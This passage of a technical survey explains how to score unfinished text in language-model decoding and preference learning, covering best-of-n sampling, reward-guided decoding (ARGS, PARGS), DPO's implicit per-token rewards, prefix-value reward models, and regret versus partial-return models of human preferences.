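The soft value suits a writer who can steer the ending but is penalized for steering. Many systems simply draw several endings and keep the best. With n draws from A, the chance that all of them are bad is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected reward of the best one is 6 − 12/2ⁿ.

| Number of endings drawn | Best of A's endings | Best of B's endings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
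| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 4 |

A is worth more when three or more endings are drawn. Only the use of the endings has changed, since both prefixes and the original model are the same. The figures hold only if the software can recognise the best ending. An imperfect reward model makes more selection mistakes as the pool grows, because there are more bad endings it might overrate.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use extra computation while answering. It shows that average reward is the right score for a prefix if the system will commit to that prefix and return one ending sampled from it. If the system instead collects several endings and chooses among them later, the value of another ending depends on the ones it already has.

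Suppose the software has already drawn B's ending, which has a reward of 4. Another draw from B would not raise the best reward. A draw from A has an even chance of raising it to 6, so it adds 1 on average, although A's average reward is 0. If the software has already drawn an ending with a reward of 6, neither prefix is worth expanding.

The best use of two draws is therefore to take one from each prefix, a plan that no single ranking of the two would produce. It works because B guarantees a decent result while A offers a chance of a better one. The expected reward is 5, compared with 3 for two draws from A and 4 for two from B. With three draws, taking one from B and two from A gives 5.5, compared with 4.5 for three from A.

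A penalty for each draw can also reverse the ranking. Suppose each draw subtracts c from the reward, and the software may draw any number of times. Drawing from A until a 6 appears takes two draws on average, so the average result is 6 − 2c. One draw from B gives 4 − c. A is better if c is less than 2, and B is better if c is more than 2.

Both amounts are what Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, call fair-cap values. A fair-cap value is the reward in hand at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals the cost of that draw. The idea comes from the Pandora's box problem, in which each box holds an unknown prize and costs something to open. Their software stops drawing responses once the reward of the best one so far exceeds a running estimate of the fair-cap value. It matched the reward of best-of-K with 15% to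 35% fewer responses on average. The tests used whole responses, but the calculation is the same for endings drawn from a prefix.

### When it is safe to discard a prefix

Search methods save computation by dropping unpromising prefixes. If the software drops every prefix that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. Hariri and colleagues call a test sound for rejection if, whenever a prefix fails it, every completion of that prefix earns zero. Only a sound test makes discarding provably safe. Rejecting prefixes for a low average is not sound, because A has an average of 0 and still leads to the best response.

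Formal rules can provide sound tests of unfinished responses. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks commands to other software while a model is still writing them. If a partial command breaks the rules, the system deletes text back to the last valid point and lets the model continue. Adding more text can't repair a command that has already broken its grammar, so if invalid commands earn no reward, deleting the error sacrifices no possible reward.

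Whether the same test is sound depends on the reward. If a single false statement makes a response worthless, "You will be there by noon" is enough to reject the hasty train answer. But if only the final time counts, rejecting it would discard the completions that end in 12.15.

The best-completion value can be a poor guide to which prefix to expand, but it is useful for deciding which prefixes to discard. When the software will keep only the best ending, it can safely discard any prefix whose best completion is no better than an ending it already has. If it already has an ending that scores 4, it can discard B but must keep A. If it has one that scores 6, it can discard both. An upper limit on the best completion is enough for this, as long as the limit is never below the true value. A trained scorer such as FaRMA's gives only an estimate, and a single estimate that is too low can cause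 the software to discard the only prefix that leads to the best response.

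## Scoring fragments with a model that learned from whole responses

Controlled Decoding and FaRMA both train a scorer on prefixes. Developers who already have a reward model could skip that step, because a reward model also outputs a number for an unfinished response. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores the text after every token with a reward model trained only on people's choices between complete responses.

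ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) considers only the k most likely next tokens. For each candidate token v, the software calculates

score(v) = log p(v) + w · r(text so far, v)

where p(v) is the frozen model's probability for the token, r is the reward model's output and w is a weight. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and another version samples. Sampling in proportion to e^score multiplies each probability by e^(w·r). This is Controlled Decoding's exponential rule, with the reward model's output in place of the value of the prefix. With w = 1.5, the setting in the main tests, a one-point lead in reward makes up for a token being about 4.5 times less likely.

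Khanov and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired chatbot replies in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless reply. The reward model picked the preferred reply in 74.6% of the pairs held back for testing. Steering a version of LLaMA-7B raised its average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding without steering. The same reward model steered the text and measured this gain, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence. GPT-4 rated the steered reply as at least as good in 64.3% of comparisons.

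Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. If the scores on prefixes were good forecasts of the final reward, giving them more weight should generally help. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight may favour short-term rewards.

### What whole responses leave open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that this kind of training allows a prefix to have any score. A response's score can be written as a sum with one term for each token, and a prefix's score is the sum of its terms so far. Bradley-Terry training compares only complete responses, so it constrains only the totals. There are more unknown terms than equations, so many sets of terms fit the same choices perfectly.

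In the extreme case, every term except the last is zero. Such a reward model ranks complete responses correctly but gives every prefix a score of zero. All the candidate tokens then get the same multiplier, so ARGS leaves the original probabilities unchanged until the final token, when it is too late to steer the response.

The theorem describes what the training permits, and a trained network may behave differently. The same weights process fragments and whole responses, so the network's scores for fragments are unlikely to be random. It probably scores a fragment much as it would a complete response that stopped there, without forecasting how the response ends. "You will be there by noon" would then score as a wrong answer, and "Two hours after 9.40 is 11.40" as an answer that never gives the arrival time.

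Rashid and colleagues showed two people pairs of summaries cut to various lengths and asked which looked more promising to complete. The reward model agreed with them 50% of the time at a quarter of the full length, 43% at half and 50% at three-quarters, but 80% on complete summaries. These figures are very rough, because there were only ten pairs at each length and the analysis left out ties.

*TreeBoN* (2024) reports a similar problem for fragments a third of the length of the full response. The fragments' rewards correlated little with those of the full responses, even when the fragments were complete in meaning. This matters for methods such as CARDS, which rely on a good segment leading to a good response.

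Steering with such scores can also make the final text worse. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied ARGS to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 54% to 45.5% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 61.5% to 55% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Labels inherited from the whole response

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too. People rarely compare fragments, so each prefix inherits the label of the response it came from. If response y beat response z, the training also treats the first i tokens of y as having beaten the first i tokens of z:

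loss at length i = −log σ( r(first i tokens of y) − r(first i tokens of z) )

A single inherited label may be wrong. Suppose the careful answer to the train question ends in 12.05 and loses to the hasty one, which ends in 12.15. Training then pushes the scorer to rate "You will be there by noon" above "Two hours after 9.40 is 11.40". Other pairs in the data may have the opposite result, and the scorer's ratings end up as a compromise between them.

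Rashid and colleagues identify this compromise in a lemma. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scorer,

σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = P( a response beginning with a beats a response beginning with b )

where the probability refers to the pairs in the dataset. The difference between the two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds of winning. If responses that begin with a win three times as often as they lose, a leads by log 3, or about 1.1 points.

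The scores depend on how the dataset's writers tended to continue each prefix. Suppose they finished the careful opening correctly 90% of the time and the hasty one 60% of the time, and that people always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise choose at random. The careful opening then wins 65% of the time and leads by 0.62 points. If the wording of both openings stayed the same, but the writers had redone the arithmetic after almost every hasty opening and finished it correctly 99% of the time, the careful opening would win only 45.5% of the time and trail by 0.18 points.

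An inherited-label score is thus a kind of value whose continuation policy is whoever or whatever wrote the dataset. Rashid and colleagues point out that, unlike the scorer in Controlled Decoding, theirs doesn't need new training for every new language model. But it may misjudge openings from a model that would finish them differently from the dataset's writers.

The score also measures the chance of winning, which can differ from the average reward. Suppose prefix A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and prefix B always leads to a reward of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B 44% of the time, so its score is only 0.24 points lower, although its average reward is four points lower. Changing A's bad reward from −6 to −600 would barely change the score, because that ending already loses almost every time.

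Sometimes no set of scores can satisfy the lemma. Suppose that three prefixes each have three equally common completions, with the following rewards.

| Prefix | Rewards of its completions |
|---|---|
| C | 20, 40, 90 |
| D | 10, 60, 80 |
| E | 30, 50, 70 |

The gaps are so large that people almost always choose the completion with the higher reward. C then beats D in five of the nine possible pairings, D beats E in five of nine, and E beats C in five of nine. To match these odds, a scorer that gives each prefix a single number would have to score C above D, D above E, and E above C, which is impossible however large the scorer is. The lemma's assumption that the scorer is flexible enough to match every win rate therefore doesn't hold here.

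Rashid and colleagues tested their steering method, PARGS, on summaries of Reddit posts, dialogue from HH-RLHF and general requests from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, trained on whole responses, scored the results.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
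| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS beat ARGS clearly on summaries and narrowly on UltraFeedback (p = 0.04), but not on dialogue (p = 0.46). A greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06 on summaries, so part of the gain there came from sampling tokens instead of choosing them greedily.

Even with perfect scores, PARGS would not reproduce the writer that best balances the reward of whole responses against drift. That writer's multipliers use soft values, which average over every possible ending. Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS instead combines two different targets at each step, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes one token shorter. They accept this because calculating the soft values exactly would take far too long.

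### Must every prefix of a better response be better?

Xie and colleagues require prefixes to inherit the ranking of their full responses. Under this requirement, which they call score consistency, if one response scores at least as high as another, every prefix of the first must also score at least as high as the equally long prefix of the second. They argue that greedy search with a score-consistent reward model would find the best response.

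They then measured how far existing reward models are from this ideal, using pairs from HH-RLHF. The reward models scored the opening of the preferred reply higher 57% of the time when given 5 tokens and 60% when given 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

Xie and colleagues compare these figures with 100%, which is too strict a standard. The measure checks the scores against people's choice between the finished replies, rather than against the reward model's own final ranking. On complete replies from the same dataset, the reward model in ARGS agreed with people only about three-quarters of the time. Pairs with identical openings also count as failures, because the measure requires a strictly higher score.

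Xie and colleagues also tested how well judges can pick the eventual winner from its opening, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of people. The judges agreed with the final choice less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% of the time at 50. The first figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because ties count as disagreements. The published prompt includes an instruction to declare a tie if the two answers are the same.

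Strong reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. One explanation is that both assess how good the text is so far, and that this is a weak predictor of which reply people will eventually prefer. If so, neither is making a mistake. A judge who calls the careful train opening better is right about the opening, even if the answer later ends in 12.05.

Score consistency doesn't allow for responses that share an opening, or for a response that starts out worse than another and ends up better. Two answers might both begin "Two hours after 9.40 is 11.40. That leaves 35 minutes, so" and differ only in the time that follows. No scorer can rank one opening above the other, because they are the same text.

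The requirement is even harder to meet with prefixes A and B. A's good ending earns 6 and B's ending earns 4, so A must score at least as high as B. But B's ending beats A's bad ending, which earns −6, so B must score at least as high as A. They must therefore have equal scores. In general, one prefix can score higher than another only if every completion of the first beats every completion of the second.

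This also undermines the guarantee about greedy search. The proof shows that the best response's next token has the highest score at every step, but it does not account for ties. A and B tie here, so the search could choose B and miss the ending that earns 6.

These conflicts matter less when inherited labels are used for training, because the labels need to be right only on average. But Xie and colleagues found that using all the labels could damage the generated text. They kept a pair of prefixes only if a second reward model also preferred the winner's prefix, and gave more weight to pairs with clearly different scores from that model. The table gives the share of ARGS replies that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered model's.

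| Scorer used with ARGS | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole responses | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| All inherited labels | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| Filtered inherited labels | 57.0% | 55.3% |

With the unfiltered labels, a recipe for eggs with tomatoes ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." This result and PARGS's unclear result on dialogue suggest that inherited labels alone are not a reliable fix, although they worked well for summaries.

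After training with the filter, the reward models still picked the eventual winner from its first 50 tokens only about 65% of the time. Better training might raise this figure, but the data probably limits it too, because many replies are not yet clearly better or worse after 50 tokens.

### Dividing a reward among tokens

Another approach is to assume that each token has a hidden reward and that people prefer the response with the higher total. A prefix's score would then be the sum of its tokens' rewards. But we can't tell from choices between whole responses how the total is divided among the tokens.

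Suppose a response has two tokens and a total reward of 1. The tokens might earn 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4, so the running score after the first token could be 0, 1 or 5 with the same total. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that if two reward functions lead to the same preferences between complete sequences, no amount of data on those preferences can distinguish them. Comparisons of fragments could distinguish them, but only if we knew what people judge when they compare fragments.

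The three splits are examples of potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ for each unfinished prefix, and set Φ = 0 for every finished response. Then change the reward of each token to

r′(token) = r(token) + Φ(prefix after the token) − Φ(prefix before the token)

When we add up the rewards of a whole response, each Φ in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the only Φ term left is −Φ(start). This term is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when we compare them. For example, suppose the rewards for two tokens are 0 and 1, and Φ(start) = 0. Setting Φ to 1 after the first token changes the rewards to 1 and 0, and setting it to 5 changes them to 5 and −4.

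In text, every change to the rewards that keeps each complete response's total the same is a form of shaping. A prefix contains its whole history, so the difference between its running totals before and after the change can always serve as its Φ.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such a change never affects which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, it is the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the task.

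That guarantee holds for a writer who plans for the total reward, but not for a method that acts on the running score. Suppose one response earns 0 for its first token and 1 for its second, while another earns 0 for both. Shaping can change the second response's rewards to 5 and −5. The totals are still 1 and 0, so the first response is better. After one token, however, the second response leads by 5 to 0, and a method like ARGS would choose it.

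### The per-token reward in DPO

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) seems to offer a way to choose among the splits. It is one of the retraining methods that Mudgal and colleagues compared with Controlled Decoding, and it trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

The starting point is the optimal writer from the soft-value calculation, here called π*. It gives each response y the probability p(y) · e^(λR(y)) / Z, where p is the original model and Z is the rescaling total. Solving for the reward gives

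R(y) = (1/λ) · log( π*(y) / p(y) ) + (1/λ) · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when two of them are compared. DPO therefore scores a response as (1/λ) · log(π(y)/p(y)), where π is the model being trained, and adjusts π until these scores fit people's choices.

The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score splits into one implicit reward for each token:

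ρ(token) = (1/λ) · log( π(token | prefix) / p(token | prefix) )

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what these rewards mean for the optimal writer. Of all the responses p might write, a share p(prefix) begins with a given prefix. The factor e^(λR) multiplies that share by its average over the prefix's completions, which is e^(λS), where S is the prefix's soft value. To find π*'s probability for the next token z, divide the new share for the longer prefix by the new share for the shorter one:

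π*(z | prefix) = p(z | prefix) · e^( λ[ S(prefix, z) − S(prefix) ] )

Taking logarithms gives

ρ*(z) = S(prefix, z) − S(prefix)

At the exact optimum, then, a token's implicit reward is the change it makes to the soft value. Rafailov and colleagues derive this as a case of shaping in which Φ is the soft value.

Suppose the original model chooses prefixes A and B equally often and λ = 1. The soft value is 4.85 before the choice, 5.31 after A and 4 after B.

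| Text | Implicit reward |
|---|---|
| A | 0.45 |
| A's good ending | 0.69 |
| A's bad ending | −11.31 |
| B | −0.85 |
| B's only ending | 0 |

Each full response's total equals its true reward minus about 4.85. For example, A followed by its good ending has a true reward of 6 and a total of about 1.15. After one choice, the running totals rank A above B, as the soft values do. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore already contain a sound prefix scorer for this purpose.

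Only one split is possible here because a language model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1. B has only one possible ending, so π* and p both give that ending a probability of 1. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore zero, and all of B's implicit reward falls on B itself. Moving five points from the ending to B would require the ending to have a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and there is no other ending to make up the remainder. More generally, the probabilities of all the complete responses determine every next-token probability, so if unlimited data settle the response probabilities, they also settle the next-token probabilities.

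Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Suppose the winning response has two tokens, each with an original probability of 0.2, so the response has probability 0.04. Training quadruples this to 0.16. Here are three of the ways it could do so, with λ = 1.

| New probability, first token | New probability, second token | Implicit reward, first token | Implicit reward, second token |
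|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.39 |

All three are proper language models and give this response the same score. They assign different probabilities to other responses, but if none of those appear in the data, all three models fit it equally well. The network's structure and the course of training then determine how the credit is divided.

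Rafailov and colleagues found signs that a model that learned from whole responses can score fragments well. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards of a DPO model identified the false details and changed little elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative result.

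Rafailov and colleagues also used the DPO model for search, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step. With this search, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer, and GPT-4 preferred them less often, which the researchers interpret as the search exploiting errors in the learned reward.

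### Training every prefix on the outcome

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, start from this gap between whole responses and their parts. They study an earlier method, Implicit PRM, which uses the same log-ratios as DPO but learns from solutions marked right or wrong. It fits only the total for a complete solution, so the rewards of its parts are "weakly identified". Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratios but trains the score of every prefix on the final result. For the first t tokens, the score is

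v(t) = (β/t) · the sum of log( π(token) / p(token) ) over those tokens

where β is a constant, and dividing by t stops the score from growing simply because the text is longer. Training pushes v above a margin m at every point in a correct solution and below −m at every point in a wrong one. As with the copied labels in Yang and Klein's method, this doesn't imply that each step is right or wrong.

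With no margin and a representative sample of solutions, σ(v) would estimate the chance of success if the model that wrote the data continued the prefix. Gao and colleagues instead use a margin and a balanced sample. They generated five solutions to each problem, dropped the problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, and kept one right and one wrong solution to each of the others. A problem solved once in five attempts therefore looks the same in the data as one solved four times, so they treat σ(v) as a score for telling prefixes apart, not as a calibrated probability.

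They compared the scorers on choosing among complete solutions and on finding the errors in ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy for the first task and average F1, a measure of success at locating errors, for the second.

| Base model of the scorer | Whole solutions, Implicit PRM | Whole solutions, IPVRM | Locating errors, Implicit PRM | Locating errors, IPVRM |
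|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

For three of the four models, training on prefixes made almost no difference to the choice between whole solutions but clearly helped to locate errors. We would expect this if training on totals leaves the parts undetermined. However, the ProcessBench solutions differ in format from the training data, while the whole solutions came from the same model as the training data. Some of the improvement in locating errors may therefore come from handling a new format better.

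The best weighting of the prefixes depended on the task. With the smallest Qwen model, giving more weight to early prefixes raised the score for locating errors from 39.1 to 40.1. Giving more weight to late prefixes raised accuracy in choosing whole solutions on one set of problems from 45.2% to 46.5%.

A model that scores prefixes accurately may not score individual tokens accurately. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, added each of five likely next tokens and let the model finish. Across 2,500 such continuations, the prefix score ranked a successful one above a failed one 64% of the time. But the change in score caused by the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

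Even perfect scores would give a low correlation in this test. If one token typically changes the chance of success by five percentage points, the correlation between the true changes and single outcomes would be only about 0.1. The result therefore doesn't prove the changes in score wrong, though it provides no evidence that they are right. Gao and colleagues don't treat these changes as estimates of a token's long-term effect.

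The scores were nevertheless useful in training. With the larger Qwen model, rewarding final answers alone gave an average accuracy of 33.5% on five sets of math problems. Adding scores from a DPO-style reward model raised this to 34.3%, and adding IPVRM's scores raised it to 36.3%.

As the language model learns, it finishes its prefixes differently, so Gao and colleagues keep updating the scorer on new solutions. In a test with the smallest Llama model, simple updates brought the scorer's accuracy down towards chance and left the language model worse than a fixed scorer did. The updates helped once the training took account of how often the model solved each problem and gave more weight to the rarer outcome.

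## When people compare clips, do they judge what happened or where it was heading?

Developers of robots and game-playing programs often ask people to watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. A program then learns a reward from many such choices. Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2017, assumed that every step in a clip has a hidden reward and that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total. On this assumption, people judge only what happened inside the clip.

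Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenge this with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, because the car hasn't hit anything yet, and the second contains a small one, so adding up the rewards favours the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second.

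### Two ways to score a clip

The total reward inside a clip is its partial return. If the steps of the clip earn r₁, r₂, …, r_T, then

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

P(A preferred to B) = σ( partial return of A − partial return of B )

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the partial return as the hidden score.

Knox and colleagues propose a different score, called regret. Write V\*(s) for the average total reward that the best possible play would still earn from situation s. If actions have no random effects, this is the best-completion value. The regret of a clip is then the amount by which its actions reduced the best total still available:

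regret = V\*(start) − [ partial return + V\*(end) ]

P(A preferred to B) = σ( regret of B − regret of A )

Suppose a vehicle loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V\*(start) is −5. One clip shows it moving two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it moving two steps away.

| Clip | Partial return | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
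| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

People would choose each clip half the time if they judged by partial return, but they would choose the first about 98% of the time if they judged by regret.

The formula needs a correction when luck is involved, since otherwise buying a lottery ticket would count as a good decision whenever the ticket won. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a clip as the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. A bad decision then has the same regret whether or not it turns out well.

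### The two rules agree on finished behaviour

If both vehicles then drive on to the goal by the shortest route, the first takes five steps in all and earns −5. The second has seven steps left after its detour, so it earns −9 in total. The gap in partial return is now four points, the same as the gap in regret.

This always happens if both clips start in the same situation, actions have no random effects and both clips run to the end of the task. There is nothing left to earn, so V\*(end) is zero for both. V\*(start) is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

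regret of B − regret of A = partial return of A − partial return of B

Without luck, then, the two rules can disagree only about fragments. A clip may lack its ending, like the one of the car speeding at the wall. It may also lack its beginning, in which case a driver can get a low partial return because of trouble that started before the clip.

Two complete answers to the same request meet all three conditions, provided the conversation ends there. The model draws its tokens at random, but adding a given token always produces the same text, so chance doesn't affect the result of an action. If we cut both answers short, the rules can rank them differently again, because partial return leaves out any reward from the rest of each answer.

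### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues had people compare clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares to find out which rule they follow. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. The participants learned these amounts and played the game before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

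Knox and colleagues dropped 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a test of the task's rules, and another 35 for preferring hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. They then measured how well each rule predicted the choices by averaging −log(probability given to the actual choice). The last column below converts this loss into a typical probability.

| Rule | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
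|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fitted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual choices well, partly because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree.

The fitted mix is the clearest evidence that people look ahead. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the weight on the value at the end of the clip was 0.94, so people cared almost as much about where the van was heading as about what it had already earned. The weight on the value at the start was −0.53, about half the −1 that regret requires, so they only partly allowed for a bad starting position.

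The training may have encouraged participants to look ahead. They learned that the aim was to maximise the van's financial outcome, and they played whole games. People who see a clip without that training may look ahead less, or less accurately.

Knox and colleagues also trained rewards on the choices and tested the driving that resulted. With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret and partial return rules both always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret rule did so more often. Some of the comparisons had been collected solely to help the partial return rule, and without them it led to worse driving than a random driver's.

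### What endless comparisons would reveal

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They call this property identifiability, and they describe three situations where it fails if people choose by partial return.

The first arises when people always choose the clip with the higher total. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were only 9. In both cases, people who judge by partial return prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so their choices can't show which action is better. Random errors would help, because people make fewer of them when the gap between totals is large, so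 the error rate would indicate the size of the gap.

The second situation arises when a task can end early. If every step scores −1, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly, but if every step scores +1, it is never to reach it. Yet changing −1 to +1 adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so it doesn't change which one is preferred.

The third concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Clips that contain only one step involve no delay, so the discount factor can't be inferred from choices based on their partial return.

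These results describe what we could learn from people who follow a rule exactly, but they don't show that people do follow it. Judging by regret requires knowing the best possible play, so someone who can't tell a good chess position from a bad one can't judge a move by its regret.

### The future that the rater has in mind

This is the main objection in Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). Suppose a rater prefers clips in which a robot goes left, because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. If a program has the true layout and is designed to treat the rater as knowing it too, it will infer that the rater values the left edge for its own sake.

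Their alternative is the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the rater's own estimate of what follows

This has the same form as the expected total for an unfinished response, but the rater's estimate can be wrong. The program learns the estimate separately from the reward, so it can attribute the rater's preference for the left edge to a mistaken belief. In chess, it could learn that a rater likes capturing the queen only because doing so usually leads to a win.

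In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial raters with the same goal but different beliefs about the edges. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons. The method also works if people judge by partial return, because the program can learn to estimate future reward as zero everywhere. They did not test the method on human choices, but they cite evidence from the original 2017 experiments, in which the learned rewards included rewards that people were anticipating.

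*SP3O* (2026) instead proposes that the rater imagines the behaviour continuing under the same policy that produced the clip. If the car could still stop in time, the best possible driver would avoid the wall, so the clip would have little regret. But a rater who expects the same reckless driver to carry on would still judge it harshly. The main difference between these preference models is thus which policy the rater imagines continuing the clip.

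Separating the reward from the estimate is harder for the openings of a response. Suppose a rater scores "Two hours after 9.40 is 11.40" one point higher than "You will be there by noon". The extra point might be a reward for accuracy so far or reflect a better expected ending. The rater would choose the same openings either way. Marklund and Van Roy can separate the two because their clips start in different places, but all openings of answers to one request start from the same text. We would have to ask the rater a more specific question to find out which they mean.

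### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers still assume that people judge by partial return. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret instead.

The usual training gives each step a number, so that the sum over a clip predicts people's choices. If people judge by regret, the numbers that fit are not rewards. They are optimal advantages:

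A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is the advantage from the first section, but with an optimal continuation policy. In the example with the goal, every step has a reward of −1. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because it receives −1 and makes the remaining path one step longer, which adds another −1.

A developer who treats these advantages as rewards can still get the right behaviour. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and all worse actions have negative advantages. So no plan can total more than 0, and only plans that always take a best action reach 0. Using advantages as rewards is a case of reward shaping with V\* as the potential. It also makes learning easier, since each step's reward already reflects the action's later effects.

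The trouble comes from errors in the learned numbers. Suppose they are all 1.5 too high, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Driving one step forward and one step back earns a point each time, so a program that maximises its total will do this forever. But a program that always takes the step with the highest number will still drive to the goal. Numbers that are too low can make a program end a task it should continue.

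Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs, with artificial raters who judged by regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which use would do better from whether the task should end and whether the program could gain by looping. Adding zero-reward steps after each task ended reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

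They then apply this to chatbots, where one action is a whole response and the next step comes after the user replies. Developers usually train the model to maximise the score of the current response and ignore later turns. If the score is a reward, ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify. If it is an optimal advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct.

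For example, a chatbot might answer the train question by asking whether both stations are in the same time zone. That response gives no arrival time, so it gets no reward yet if the reward is for a correct time. It could still be the best response, and a rater who thinks about the next turn might choose it.

Knox and colleagues conclude that regret gives a more consistent account of why this training works, although the code would be the same under either interpretation. They offer no new experiments on language models. They also assume that raters can foresee how a conversation will go, which is harder than seeing that a van is driving away from its destination.

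### Changing the rule that people follow

If people don't follow the rule a developer assumes, the developer can change the rule or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. They trained others to calculate one of these scores and choose by it. For a third group, they changed only the question they asked.

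The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgements by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judgements by regret. The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicted correctly, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
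|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, regret predicted more choices than partial return in every experiment. Participants trained to use partial return also rated their agreement with their rule lower, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. But they could follow it when asked, and changing only the wording moved their choices towards it. The groups were small, with about 40 people each when the scores were shown and nine or ten in the other experiments.

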